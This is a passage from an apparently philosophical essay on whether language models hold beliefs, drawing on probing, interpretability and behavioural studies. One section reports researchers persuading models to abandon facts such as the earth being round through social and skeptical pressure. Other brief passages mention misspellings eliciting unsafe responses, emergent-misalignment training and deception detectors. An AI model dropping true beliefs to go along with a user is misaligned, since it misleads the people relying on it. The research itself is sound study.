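According to Schwitzgebel, Juliet fits only part of the pattern of someone who believes that the races are equally intelligent. He thinks it is neither simply true nor simply false that she believes this, and that once we have described how she speaks, judges and reacts, there is no further fact to discover. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that people store beliefs in separate fragments, so one belief can contradict another without the person noticing. On a view like theirs, Juliet might fully believe that the races are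 equally intelligent and also believe that they are not, with different situations bringing out each belief.

Representationalists can also ask whether a stored belief or a mere association causes Juliet's reactions to her students. If a belief causes them, the right evidence might change them, as it changed people's attitudes to Ibbonif, whereas a mere association might require a different kind of training. Schwitzgebel can reply that his theory also distinguishes these possibilities, because how Juliet would respond to evidence is one of her dispositions. His theory can distinguish them, but it only describes the difference, while a theory of what she has stored might explain it.

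Antony's more general objection to dispositionalism is that dispositionalists can't say how a belief's effects depend on a person's desires without relying on logical relations that inner sentences would explain. But Stalnaker describes this dependence without mentioning inner sentences. Antony's objection is stronger as a demand to explain why anyone's brain works this way, which dispositionalism doesn't do.

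Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, proposes that the two sides use the word "belief" for different things. When people say in everyday life what someone believes, they describe a broad pattern in how that person acts and reacts. Some cognitive scientists use the same word for inner states that help to produce behavior. Both may exist, and if scientists found no inner states of the right kind, people would still believe things in the everyday sense.

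Curry's proposal fits well with how we describe animals' beliefs. When we say that Fido thinks his master is home, we expect him to run to the door, to wait there if it is shut, and to lose interest if he sees his master drive away. A neuroscientist who found no sentences in Fido's brain would have reason to reject Fodor's theory as applied to dogs, but could still say that Fido thinks his master is home.

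## What sentence-based views imply for language models

Unlike Fido, who seems to want things but has no sentences, a large language model constantly produces sentences but may not believe or want anything. Frey denied that animals have beliefs because they lack language, so his argument might seem to support attributing beliefs to the model.

### Frey's criterion

Frey argued that belief requires language, not that language is enough for belief. A believer must also hold some sentence true. A model can produce "The door is locked" without holding it true, for example as a line in a story, a translation from Italian, or an example of a four-word sentence. Storing sentences isn't enough either, since books store thousands of them and have no beliefs. The basic task in training a model is to predict the next word, and predicting a word confidently is different from believing the resulting sentence.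 For example, "flat" is the most likely next word after "Members of the Flat Earth Society say that the earth is", regardless of the earth's actual shape.

Some people conclude that models have no beliefs because this kind of training doesn't make them value truth. Chalmers replies that developers usually train models further and reward true answers, and that predicting text very well may itself require mostly true beliefs about the world. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that a model holds anything true in Frey's sense. Rewarding true sentences might only make a model good at producing them. People also hold many sentences true without caring much about truth, so valuing truth can't be what Frey meant by holding a sentence true.

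To stop the regress of beliefs about sentences, Frey has to treat holding a sentence true as a basic attitude, which leaves us with no definition to apply to a machine. With people we hardly notice the gap, because we can see how they act on a sentence. We could look for something similar in a language model by checking whether it relies on the sentence in answering other questions and drops it when the evidence changes. But that would test for a functional state, and a dog can pass part of the test without any sentence. If holding true involves something more, Frey didn't explain what. So although his criterion gives a definite answer about dogs, we can't use it to decide whether a language model has beliefs.

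### What a model's activations are

Fodor's criterion is about what happens inside the model. A model divides a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers called a *vector*. Each layer of the model recalculates the vectors, so that each token's vector comes to depend on the tokens before it. The numbers the model calculates for a particular text are its *activations*. Its *weights* are the numbers that govern the calculation, and they normally stay the same after training. Chalmers suggests that a network would encode active judgments in its activations and inactive beliefs in its weights. If a model has anything like the belief about beer that Sydney keeps while asleep, it is in the weights.

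Nobody can see a sentence by inspecting these numbers, and some critics doubt that they represent anything. These critics think of a model as a huge look-up table that pairs inputs with memorized outputs. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that this account is incomplete. He holds that an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it makes the system's behavior reliable across varied circumstances, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behavior.

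One of Yetman's examples is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. Researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible games, then tested it on games of every kind. Its moves were legal 99.98 percent of the time. A table of memorized games would have had no entry for many of the positions. In another study, a model saw sixty numerical color codes paired with color names, then had to name colors from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time. When researchers rotated the whole color space, which changed every pairing but kept the relations between colors, the model did about as well, at 36 percent. When they shuffled the pairings at random, the rate fell to 13 percent.

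Yetman admits that behavior alone can't prove that a system has a representation. A driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have a map, or she may have tried every road. But he thinks these results make the look-up table explanation very implausible, and that researchers can test for representations by examining the activations directly. He takes no position on whether such representations are beliefs. The representations aren't obviously sentence-like, since a representation of a game board or a space of colors could easily be a kind of map. Fodor's criterion requires evidence of a more specific structure.

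### Who is clever, the doctor or the lawyer?

The best evidence of such structure comes from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They started from the problem of how a list of numbers could record who did what to whom. Suppose 1 stands for cats and 2 for dogs. If a network simply adds the numbers for the animals in a sentence, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to 3. It can keep them apart by giving each grammatical role a list of its own, such as (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. It multiplies each animal's number by the list for its role and adds the results. Leaving out the verb, we get:

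- cats chase dogs: 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 2)
- dogs chase cats: 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (2, 1)

In a realistic version, each word also has a long list of numbers, and the network multiplies every number in the word's list by every number in the role's list. Further steps can stretch and rotate the result until no pattern is visible, though the structure is still there. Paul Smolensky, who co-wrote the paper, proposed this scheme in 1990 as a way to design networks. The new hypothesis is that ordinary networks develop it without being designed to.

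To test this, McCoy and colleagues trained ten small networks to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Each network had one part that converted the list into a vector and another that produced the answer from that vector. The researchers replaced the converting part with a formula that used only the letters and their positions, counted from both ends. The answering part still gave the right list at least 99.98 percent of the time in every network. A formula that ignored the order of the letters did badly. It did well only with networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task for which the original order doesn't matter.

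They found similar structure in seven large language models and studied one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, more closely as it worked on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could also change a model's behavior by editing its activations. After a model had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the role of describing the subject to the role of describing the object. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A formula they had fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject also worked for sentences in which it was.

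We should expect these results if the models have role-filler independence, one of the six signs of a language of thought that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues listed. The results also bear on the objection by Attah and Machery, who offered certain neural networks as rivals to a language of thought, because a network that has sentence-like structure itself isn't much of a rival. But the researchers had to decide in advance which roles to look for, and they describe the structure of the vectors without explaining how a network produces them. So they haven't shown that a model thinks by applying rules to inner sentences, as Fodor supposed people do.

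Better evidence of sentence-like structure in a language model also wouldn't be enough to show that the model has beliefs. A reader of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" has to keep track of who is clever, but she doesn't have to believe that the doctor exists. On Fodor's theory, an inner sentence is a belief only if it is in the belief box, and editing the sentence doesn't reveal which box it is in.

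### Learning what "wudsy" means

A language of thought is also supposed to have symbols for "and", "or" and "not". Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, looked for these in language models with a task already given to people. The participant sees up to five shapes of various sizes and colors, guesses which of them are "wudsy", learns the right answers, and goes on to the next set. Over 25 sets she may work out that "wudsy" means, for example, blue or small but not both. The models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" instead of seeing the shapes. Of the 112 rules, 34 needed only logical words like "and", "or" and "not". The other 78 also referred to other objects in the set, as in "the same shape as a yellow object".

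In the first of four experiments, ten models did the task without special training. These are the scores of two of the best, over the last quarter of the objects:

| | Simpler rules | Rules involving the rest of the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to sort the objects and state its rule. On the simpler rules, its sorting agreed with its stated rule 96.3 percent of the time, but its final rule was equivalent to the correct one in only 44.1 percent of cases, and in none of the harder ones. A symbolic program that had built-in logical operators and searched for the most probable rule found an equivalent one in 82.4 percent of the simpler cases and 22.7 percent of the harder ones. GPT-4 tended to string features together. When the rule was "circle or blue", it gave the correct but clumsy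 "blue or (yellow or green circle)".

The third experiment tested whether a model makes the same mistakes as people. After further training on people's answers, Gemma 7B accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in how people labeled objects in new lists, more than the symbolic program did. A version trained on the correct answers was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6 percent. In the fourth experiment, the researchers left 20 rules out of the training, and the model matched people on those rules about as well as before. But the training barely helped with rules about which color was in the majority or minority, an idea none of the other rules used. The model had apparently learned something about the logical parts that rules share.

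Loo and colleagues conclude that if having logical concepts is part of having a language of thought, some language models meet that condition. But they doubt that the models simply carry out the symbolic program in another form, because the models' rules and errors differ from the program's. They also leave open whether "or" in a model's rule has its logical meaning or only a similar one. Critics raised much the same doubt about people, whose reasoning may only approximate logic. The experiment seems to me good evidence that models can do what logical symbols were supposed to explain, and weaker evidence that they contain such symbols.

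### Abilities without built-in symbols

Fodor argued that people must think in inner sentences because they can combine ideas and produce new ones, and language models now have many of the same abilities. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that about 67 percent of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early model, had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data. Later models could write a proof about prime numbers as a Shakespearean poem. A misspelling or changed capitalization can still lead a model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, a lapse Fodor would have cited as evidence for his view. But Griffiths and colleagues think the gap between models and people is now small enough to undermine his argument. If a network with no built-in symbols can combine ideas and produce new ones, people's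 ability to do so doesn't show that they think in symbols.

McCoy and colleagues' results complicate this conclusion, since a network without built-in symbols may develop something like them during training. Both points can be right, but we can't determine from a system's abilities whether it has sentence-like representations, so we have to examine its internal workings.

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, instead calls language models a "possibility proof" that a system can learn to reason in a natural language without first having a language of thought. The models start without an inner code and learn from huge amounts of text to draw sensible conclusions about physics, people and politics. He thinks language makes such reasoning manageable because it leaves so much out. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, while a fifteen-second video of the theft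 takes up about 12 million, most of which encode details that don't matter.

This conflicts with Fodor's claim that the inner code has to come first, but not with finding sentence-like structure in trained models, which may have acquired that structure from the language they learned. Rothschild is careful about what follows for humans, who encounter far less text than a model is trained on and understand much about objects and other people before they can talk. He also uses "reasoning" to mean only producing good inferences, which leaves open whether a model believes its conclusions.

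### Agents that keep their goals in a file

Programmers build some systems to store inner sentences, so researchers don't have to search for them. One example is a *language agent*, a program that stores its plans, goals and memories as text and uses a language model to choose actions.

Suppose an agent's job is to keep an office kitchen supplied. Its goal file contains the sentence "There is coffee in the kitchen". Its memory file contains "The coffee tin is empty" and "The shop on Mill Street sells coffee". The program gives both files to a language model and prompts it for a plan. The model writes "Order coffee from the shop on Mill Street", and the program places the order. If the shop replies that it is closed until Monday, the program adds this to the memory file, and the model's next plan is to order from another shop.

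If the programmer now moves "There is coffee in the kitchen" from the goal file to the memory file and deletes the note about the empty tin, the agent orders nothing. The same sentence works like a desire in the goal file and like a belief in the memory file. Fodor's "belief box" and "desire box" were only a way of talking about causal roles, but this agent keeps the sentences in separate files, which are close to literal boxes.

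Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents have beliefs and desires on most philosophical theories. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town inhabited by language agents. Each agent has a written backstory and records what it observes. The program picks out important memories, has a language model draw general conclusions from them, and uses the results to plan the agent's day. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans.

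The theories give these verdicts on such an agent:

| Theory | Does the agent have beliefs and desires? |
|---|---|
| Stalnaker's dispositionalism | Yes. It tends to act in ways that would bring about the party if its beliefs were true. |
| Interpretationism | Yes. Without the goal of a party, its many conversations would have little in common. |
| Representationalism | Yes. Its stored sentences have content and help cause what it does. |
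| Lewis's functionalism | Yes. Its designers made the stored sentences work as common sense takes beliefs and desires to work. |
| Psychofunctionalism | Perhaps not, because it is built so differently from a human being. |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | Only as a borderline case of belief, if it has no conscious experience. |
| Desire as a disposition to feel pleasure | It has no desires if it can't be conscious. |

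Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write of language agents, "Their language of thought is English!" This is fair as long as the sentences actually guide what the agents do. If a file called "goals" contained "You want to keep your messages short" and the agent went on sending long ones, that sentence would be an ignored instruction rather than a desire. The party is a better example of a desire because the goal shaped many different actions over time.

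A harder problem is whose beliefs and desires these are. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a novelist who works out what each of her characters would do, given what they believe and want. To avoid crediting the characters with minds, they propose that a thing, such as a puppet, has no beliefs or desires of its own if someone else's thoughts about its behavior explain everything it does. A language model that plans a Smallville agent's day from a written backstory does something very similar to what the novelist does. If the model has thoughts about what the agent will do, the agent might have no beliefs or desires of its own.

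Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that the model is part of the agent. They compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex, and a person is not a puppet of her own brain. This answer seems reasonable for an agent that always runs on the same model, but less convincing when one model plans the days of a whole town, because the model then looks less like each inhabitant's brain and more like an author. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are also more doubtful about language models outside such agents, which may not have stable enough desires. That question depends on tests of goals.

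### Whether such an agent can be well or badly off

On one of the most popular theories of wellbeing, a life goes well to the extent that the desires in it are satisfied. If the Smallville agent wants a party, its desire is satisfied when the party happens, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that things may go well or badly for the agent itself. They reach similar results from theories on which knowledge and achievement are good in themselves, since an agent might have both. The theory that only pleasure matters is less favorable to this conclusion. But many philosophers think a pleasant experience is one that its subject wants to have, or is pleased to be having, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think an agent could meet some version of that condition.

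The obvious objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that isn't conscious. They first reply that we don't know that language agents aren't conscious. According to one theory, a state is conscious when a system makes it available to many of the system's parts at once, and an agent's memory file may already make states available in something like this way.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's more ambitious reply is that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness. Many philosophers think that a person's life can go better without any change in how it feels to her, for example when something she wants happens without her knowledge. If a satisfied desire is good for her apart from how it feels, it is unclear why it should be good only for creatures that feel something. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then give it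 a single experience, an unchanging field of white. It would be strange if this addition made all its satisfied desires good for it when they weren't before.

The white field is a good argument against the view that any experience is enough for wellbeing. It is weaker against the view that a desire matters only if its owner could *feel* its satisfaction or frustration, because the white field has nothing to do with the being's desires. Someone who holds this second view can still say that Sydney's life goes better when a wish of hers comes true without her knowing, since finding out would please her. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider proposals that only special kinds of desire matter for wellbeing and find them ad hoc, but this one has some appeal. They don't claim to have proved that any AI system has wellbeing, but they think the possibility is serious enough to call for extreme caution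 in how people treat these systems.

### Reading attitudes off a model's internals

A language agent may keep its goals in a file that anyone can read, but the language model inside it has no such file of its own. Chalmers proposes that researchers learn to identify a system's propositional attitudes from its internal workings, a program he calls *propositional interpretability*. The long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running record of the system's beliefs and goals. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then an 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. The log could never be complete, because a system that believes the door is locked may also count as believing endlessly many things that follow, such as that the door is locked or the moon is made of cheese. Chalmers would settle for recording the most important attitudes.

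Current methods achieve parts of this. One method rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. When researchers applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, the list had 34 million entries, with around a hundred active at a time. One entry became active in response to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. The method reveals concepts better than propositions, which Chalmers points out is an important limitation. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

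Another method uses a *probe*, a small program trained to detect from the activations whether something is so. Ordinary probes need separate training for each proposition. Jiahai Feng and colleagues avoided this by using one probe for names, one for countries, and another that detects which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can extract the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. They are meant to detect something like belief, and it isn't clear how to extend them to goals. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers have ready-made sentences about goals and probabilities. But these sentences are often wrong about how the model reached its answer, and they leave a lot out.

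Chalmers states that his program doesn't require a language of thought. A log is written in sentences because people have to read it, but the state it records may be a map or some other pattern. Researchers have used probes on the Othello model to test whether a particular square has a black disc on it, and they can record the answer in English even if the model represents the whole board at once.

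Sentence-like structure would, however, make a log much easier to produce. With a hundred names and fifty countries, there are 5,000 propositions about who lives where, far too many to train a probe for each. If a model represents names, countries and the links between them separately, a few probes can cover them all. This is a practical advantage for the people reading the log, but it gives no reason to think that a system without such structure lacks beliefs or desires to log.

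Chalmers also lets the log cover *generalized* propositional attitudes, which include a thermostat's goal, so researchers can use it to predict what a system will do without first deciding whether the system has a mind. But the log must still distinguish between attitudes. If a probe finds "The door is locked" in a model's activations, the model may represent the door as actually locked or only as locked in a story.

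## Whether language models have states that work as beliefs

Suppose someone tells a language model that the back door of a shop is locked and asks it to write instructions for a courier. If the model takes the door to be locked, it should send the courier to the front. It should also say that the shop's cat can't have got out the back, and change both answers if it learns that the owner has unlocked the door. If the door is locked only in a story, the lock should affect what the characters do but not where the model sends the courier.

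On a functional view, a language model believes that a door is locked if it has a state that responds to evidence, combines with the model's other information and the task at hand, and guides its output in many different situations. One correct answer is weak evidence of such a state, because the model could have memorized it. Researchers have therefore studied both the internal workings of models and how consistent their answers are with one another.

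### Reading and changing a model's activations

Researchers who look for beliefs inside a language model usually begin by running many true and false statements through it. They then train a classifier, called a probe, to identify the true statements from the model's activations alone. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such experiment on small models, including Llama-3-8B. Activations from the middle layers predicted truth best, so these models apparently distinguish true statements from false ones well before they produce any output.

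Suppose, for simplicity, that the activations for each statement are just two numbers. The true statements average (4, 3) and the false ones average (1, 2). Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (3, 1), the direction from false to true. The probe scores a statement by multiplying its first number by 3 and its second by 1, then adding the results. The average true statement scores 4 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 15 and the average false one scores 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, so the probe classifies anything above the midpoint, 10, as true. A new statement with activations (3, 4) scores 13 and is classified as true.

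Researchers can then move the activations along this direction. Subtracting (3, 1) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 3), which scores only 3. If the model now answers as though the statement were false, that is evidence that its answers depend on what the probe measures. If its answers stay the same, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use.

### Four conditions for a belief

A probe might pick up something other than belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore proposed four conditions that an internal representation should meet: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

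*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should have learned. A probe would meet this standard if it classified "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false, and did equally well on other settled facts. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to meet it, with accuracy above 80 percent on common facts, but the statements they used included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had detected something that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences.

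A systematically deceived believer can be wrong about almost everything. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness might be a better standard for beliefs in principle than truth, but it is much harder to test. They also want beliefs to help explain why models perform so well, and true beliefs do that better. So accuracy seems to be a good way to find beliefs rather than part of what makes a state a belief.

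*Coherence* means that the representation fits together logically and doesn't depend on wording. A model passes if it represents "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as equally likely to be true. It fails if it represents "Seven is larger than two" as true and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" as false. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer who is 70 percent confident that it's even should be 30 percent confident that it's odd. But coherence isn't enough to show that a model has beliefs, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent.

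*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the representation works across different topics. A direction that separates true from false statements about numbers, for example, would also have to do so for statements about cities and plants. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it makes a model's beliefs easier for us to read. They allow that a model without it might still keep track of the truth piecemeal. A functionalist should agree, because whether a state is a belief shouldn't depend on how convenient it is for an observer. Stich gave the same reason against requiring a belief to have content that we can state.

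*Use* means that the model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain rather than a newspaper or an apple. It would pass the test for use if it recommended the newspaper after researchers pushed its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a case where a model failed such a test. Models had to continue sequences produced by a process whose current state they couldn't observe, so a good predictor would keep an estimate of that state. A probe could read such an estimate from the activations of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, but altering the activations didn't change the model's predictions in the way it should have if the model were using the estimate.

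Of the four, use comes closest to what a functionalist means by belief. It is also the hardest to test, because a belief's effects depend on other factors, such as the model's goals. A model trying to inform someone and a model trying to deceive someone would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things.

### Testing the four conditions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models on all four conditions. They put probes on a model's overall activations and on single *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Their results were:

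| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across subjects |
| Use | Moving activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the model did |

The results were particularly good for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that some standard theories, such as an undemanding form of functionalism, allow language models to have propositional attitudes.

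The result for use is the most important, because it connects the representation to behavior. The result for uniformity is weaker evidence than it looks, since a probe trained on varied subjects will tend to find a direction that works for all of them, and the model may not rely on that direction for every subject. Moderate coherence is a shortcoming, because if rewording a sentence changes the probe's reading, the probe is partly detecting the wording rather than what the sentence claims. But we attribute beliefs to people even though their beliefs aren't fully coherent either.

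*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models often stand by a wrong answer even when they have the knowledge to correct it. Probes showed that models tended to represent the answers they stood by as correct and the ones they took back as incorrect, even when this didn't match the facts. Changing this representation changed whether a model took its answer back. We would expect a belief to work this way, since a person also defends an answer because she thinks it is right, even if it is wrong.

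### Predicting choices from a single number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, started from behavior instead. If a model believes to some degree that a patient has kidney disease, that degree of belief should show up in all its answers about the patient. An observer who infers that degree from some of the answers should then be able to predict the others.

The study tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the models used a patient's medical and personal information to decide whether to test for chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out who among them is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, they read about two conditions of a social science experiment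 and predicted which had produced the higher average result. Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they used the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(*z*), where logit(*z*) = log(*z* / (1 − *z*)).

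The numbers α and β can differ between prompts, but β must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer yes or no when *z* is one third. Raising *z* to one half then makes "yes" 67 percent likely if β is 1 and 97 percent likely if β is 5. A model with a high β behaves almost as if it had a rule to say yes whenever its belief passes a certain level, and the stronger models came closer to this.

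The researchers estimated *z* from a model's judgments of likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two underlying numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

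Some of the prompts described the same decision in three different ways. One version offered a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, this bet is worth taking when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one third. Another version told the model to act if the probability was above one third, and the last stated that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to treating all three versions alike.

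Herrmann and Levinstein argued that bets can't reveal a model's beliefs, because nobody can pay a model and it might not care about money. But a model doesn't have to care about the points, because the prompt supplies the goal. The capable models combined that goal with something that stayed the same across prompts. Fido's belief about the bone likewise leads him to do different things depending on what he wants.

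These results are nearly all the evidence an interpretationist could ask for, at least for one-step decisions about a single yes-or-no question. A functionalist needs more, because Block's imaginary machine, which looks up a stored reply to everything, could produce the same pattern of answers. Smolin and Wilder leave open what inside the models produces the pattern, and they accept that a skeptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. The experiments that change activations provide some of the evidence a functionalist needs, since they show that some internal states affect answers roughly as beliefs do. Nobody has yet shown that the number inferred from a model's choices and the direction found by a probe reflect the same internal state.

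Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to the model in general or to the model in one conversation. They had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. So a model can come to believe a patient is ill in one conversation and doubt it in another, though both start from the same weights and facts.

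### Talking a model out of the round earth

People easily give up the belief that a friend still lives in Germany if someone tells them she has moved. They are much more reluctant to give up beliefs that many of their other beliefs depend on. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) looks for similar reluctance in language models, using five claims: that the earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that the moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

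The researchers tried to talk models out of these claims without giving evidence against them. Sometimes they told the model that friends or partners have to share each other's beliefs. Sometimes they got it to agree that its convictions were only statistical products of its training, and argued that it therefore couldn't be sure of anything. Eight models available in October 2025 all dropped the claims, usually after three to eight turns. After one such conversation GPT-4o agreed that the earth was flat and described the sun circling overhead "like a lamp across the ceiling of a vast room".

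Eight newer models, tested in February 2026, were better at resisting appeals to friendship. Some spotted the contradiction the researchers were leading them into and rejected the premise behind it. But the researchers got all eight to give in too, mostly with arguments about whether a model can know anything. No model replied, as many people would, that it couldn't answer the argument but still thought the earth was round.

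Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models didn't treat these claims as core beliefs under the conditions of the test. But their standard was strict. They counted a model as giving in if it suspended judgment, even without accepting the false claim, and in their summary of the results, they marked a turn as a failure if the model gave in on even one of five runs. They also didn't test people with the same conversations. A student who has spent an hour with a skeptical philosopher might well admit that she can't be certain the earth is round, yet still rely on its being round when she plans a trip.

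Even if models have no core beliefs, they could still have ordinary ones, since a belief that is given up too easily is still a belief until then. The more serious possibility is that the models' beliefs never changed and they were only going along with the user. Sokol and colleagues instructed the models not to accept the claims merely for the sake of argument, but acknowledge that the models may have done so without saying it. The researchers suggest using probes to check whether a model's internal representation changes when it gives in.

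### Pretending and believing

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play historical figures such as Darwin. They then probed the models' activations for statements that the figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

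Telling a model to be Darwin was enough to make it identify as him every time, but it changed the probe's readings very little. The role did leave a trace, since false claims that Darwin would have accepted scored higher than false claims he would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried stronger methods, which change the model's weights. In one, they trained it on 300 answers written in character. In another, called Open Character Training, they trained it more deeply on the figure's outlook. For comparison, they trained models in a way that produces *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in general. They then put a false claim in the model's mouth, asked whether it was sure, and tested whether it would reason from the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

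| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The claims differed between rows. The 0.28 figure is for false statements about historical evils, such as denials that an atrocity took place.

The model trained on Darwin's answers seems to be playing a role without believing what it says. The model trained with Open Character Training is harder to judge. It defended its claims about as often as the misaligned model did, but the probe's readings rose less than half as much. It also still had a prompt during the test telling it which figure to be, so it may have been acting too, only more consistently. The misaligned model is the best case for saying that training changed what a model believed, because it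 had no historical role to play and it defended false claims, reasoned from them and represented them as closer to true. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probes may partly measure something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

A prompt can also change a model's belief without any training. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. It was then very hard to get Gemini to say it was anything else. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" had a much weaker effect. In another test, Gemini played a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. It assured the President that the documents there were safe, and described its own stiff posture between lines of dialogue. After role-play prompts like this, models almost always went back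 to describing themselves as Gemini once told they could stop role-playing.

Smith and colleagues think that Gemini really came to believe it was Qwen but never believed it was guarding the White House. This seems the best explanation. The change of belief also looks fairly reasonable, since a model has little evidence about its own identity except what people tell it. Similarly, a woman who wakes up in a hospital with no memory will probably believe a doctor who tells her that her name is Anna. So context-dependent answers don't by themselves count against a model's having beliefs. We need to know whether the context gave the model evidence, gave it a part to play, or persistently pressured it into agreeing.

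### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes can't settle whether language models have beliefs because they can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*. To accept something is to treat it as given for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent, and reason consistently from this, but refuse to lend him her car because she doesn't believe it. Acceptance depends on what she is doing and what is at stake, whereas her belief depends on the evidence and stays much the same outside court.

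A representation of what a model merely accepts could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, because it could often be accurate, be fairly coherent, cover many subjects and guide what the model writes. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study behavior first, varying the prompts, the earlier conversation, the training and the tools a model can use. They compare this to research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists first applied electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realized that prey produce much more localized signals, and by imitating these they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they had missed.

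Friedman and Duede are right that a probe's reading means little until we know how the model behaves in different situations. Smolin and Wilder went beyond probing by varying the stakes, as one would to find out whether the lawyer believes her client. In capable models, the same inferred number kept predicting the choices. This is better evidence of belief than of acceptance, though the stakes were imaginary. A stronger test would give a model a real task with tools, such as running a shop's deliveries, and check whether it still treats the back door as locked when a mistake would ruin its work.

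### "It's only matrix multiplication"

Some people think none of this evidence matters because we already know that language models predict the next word by multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. If that explains everything a model writes, there seems to be nothing left for beliefs to explain.

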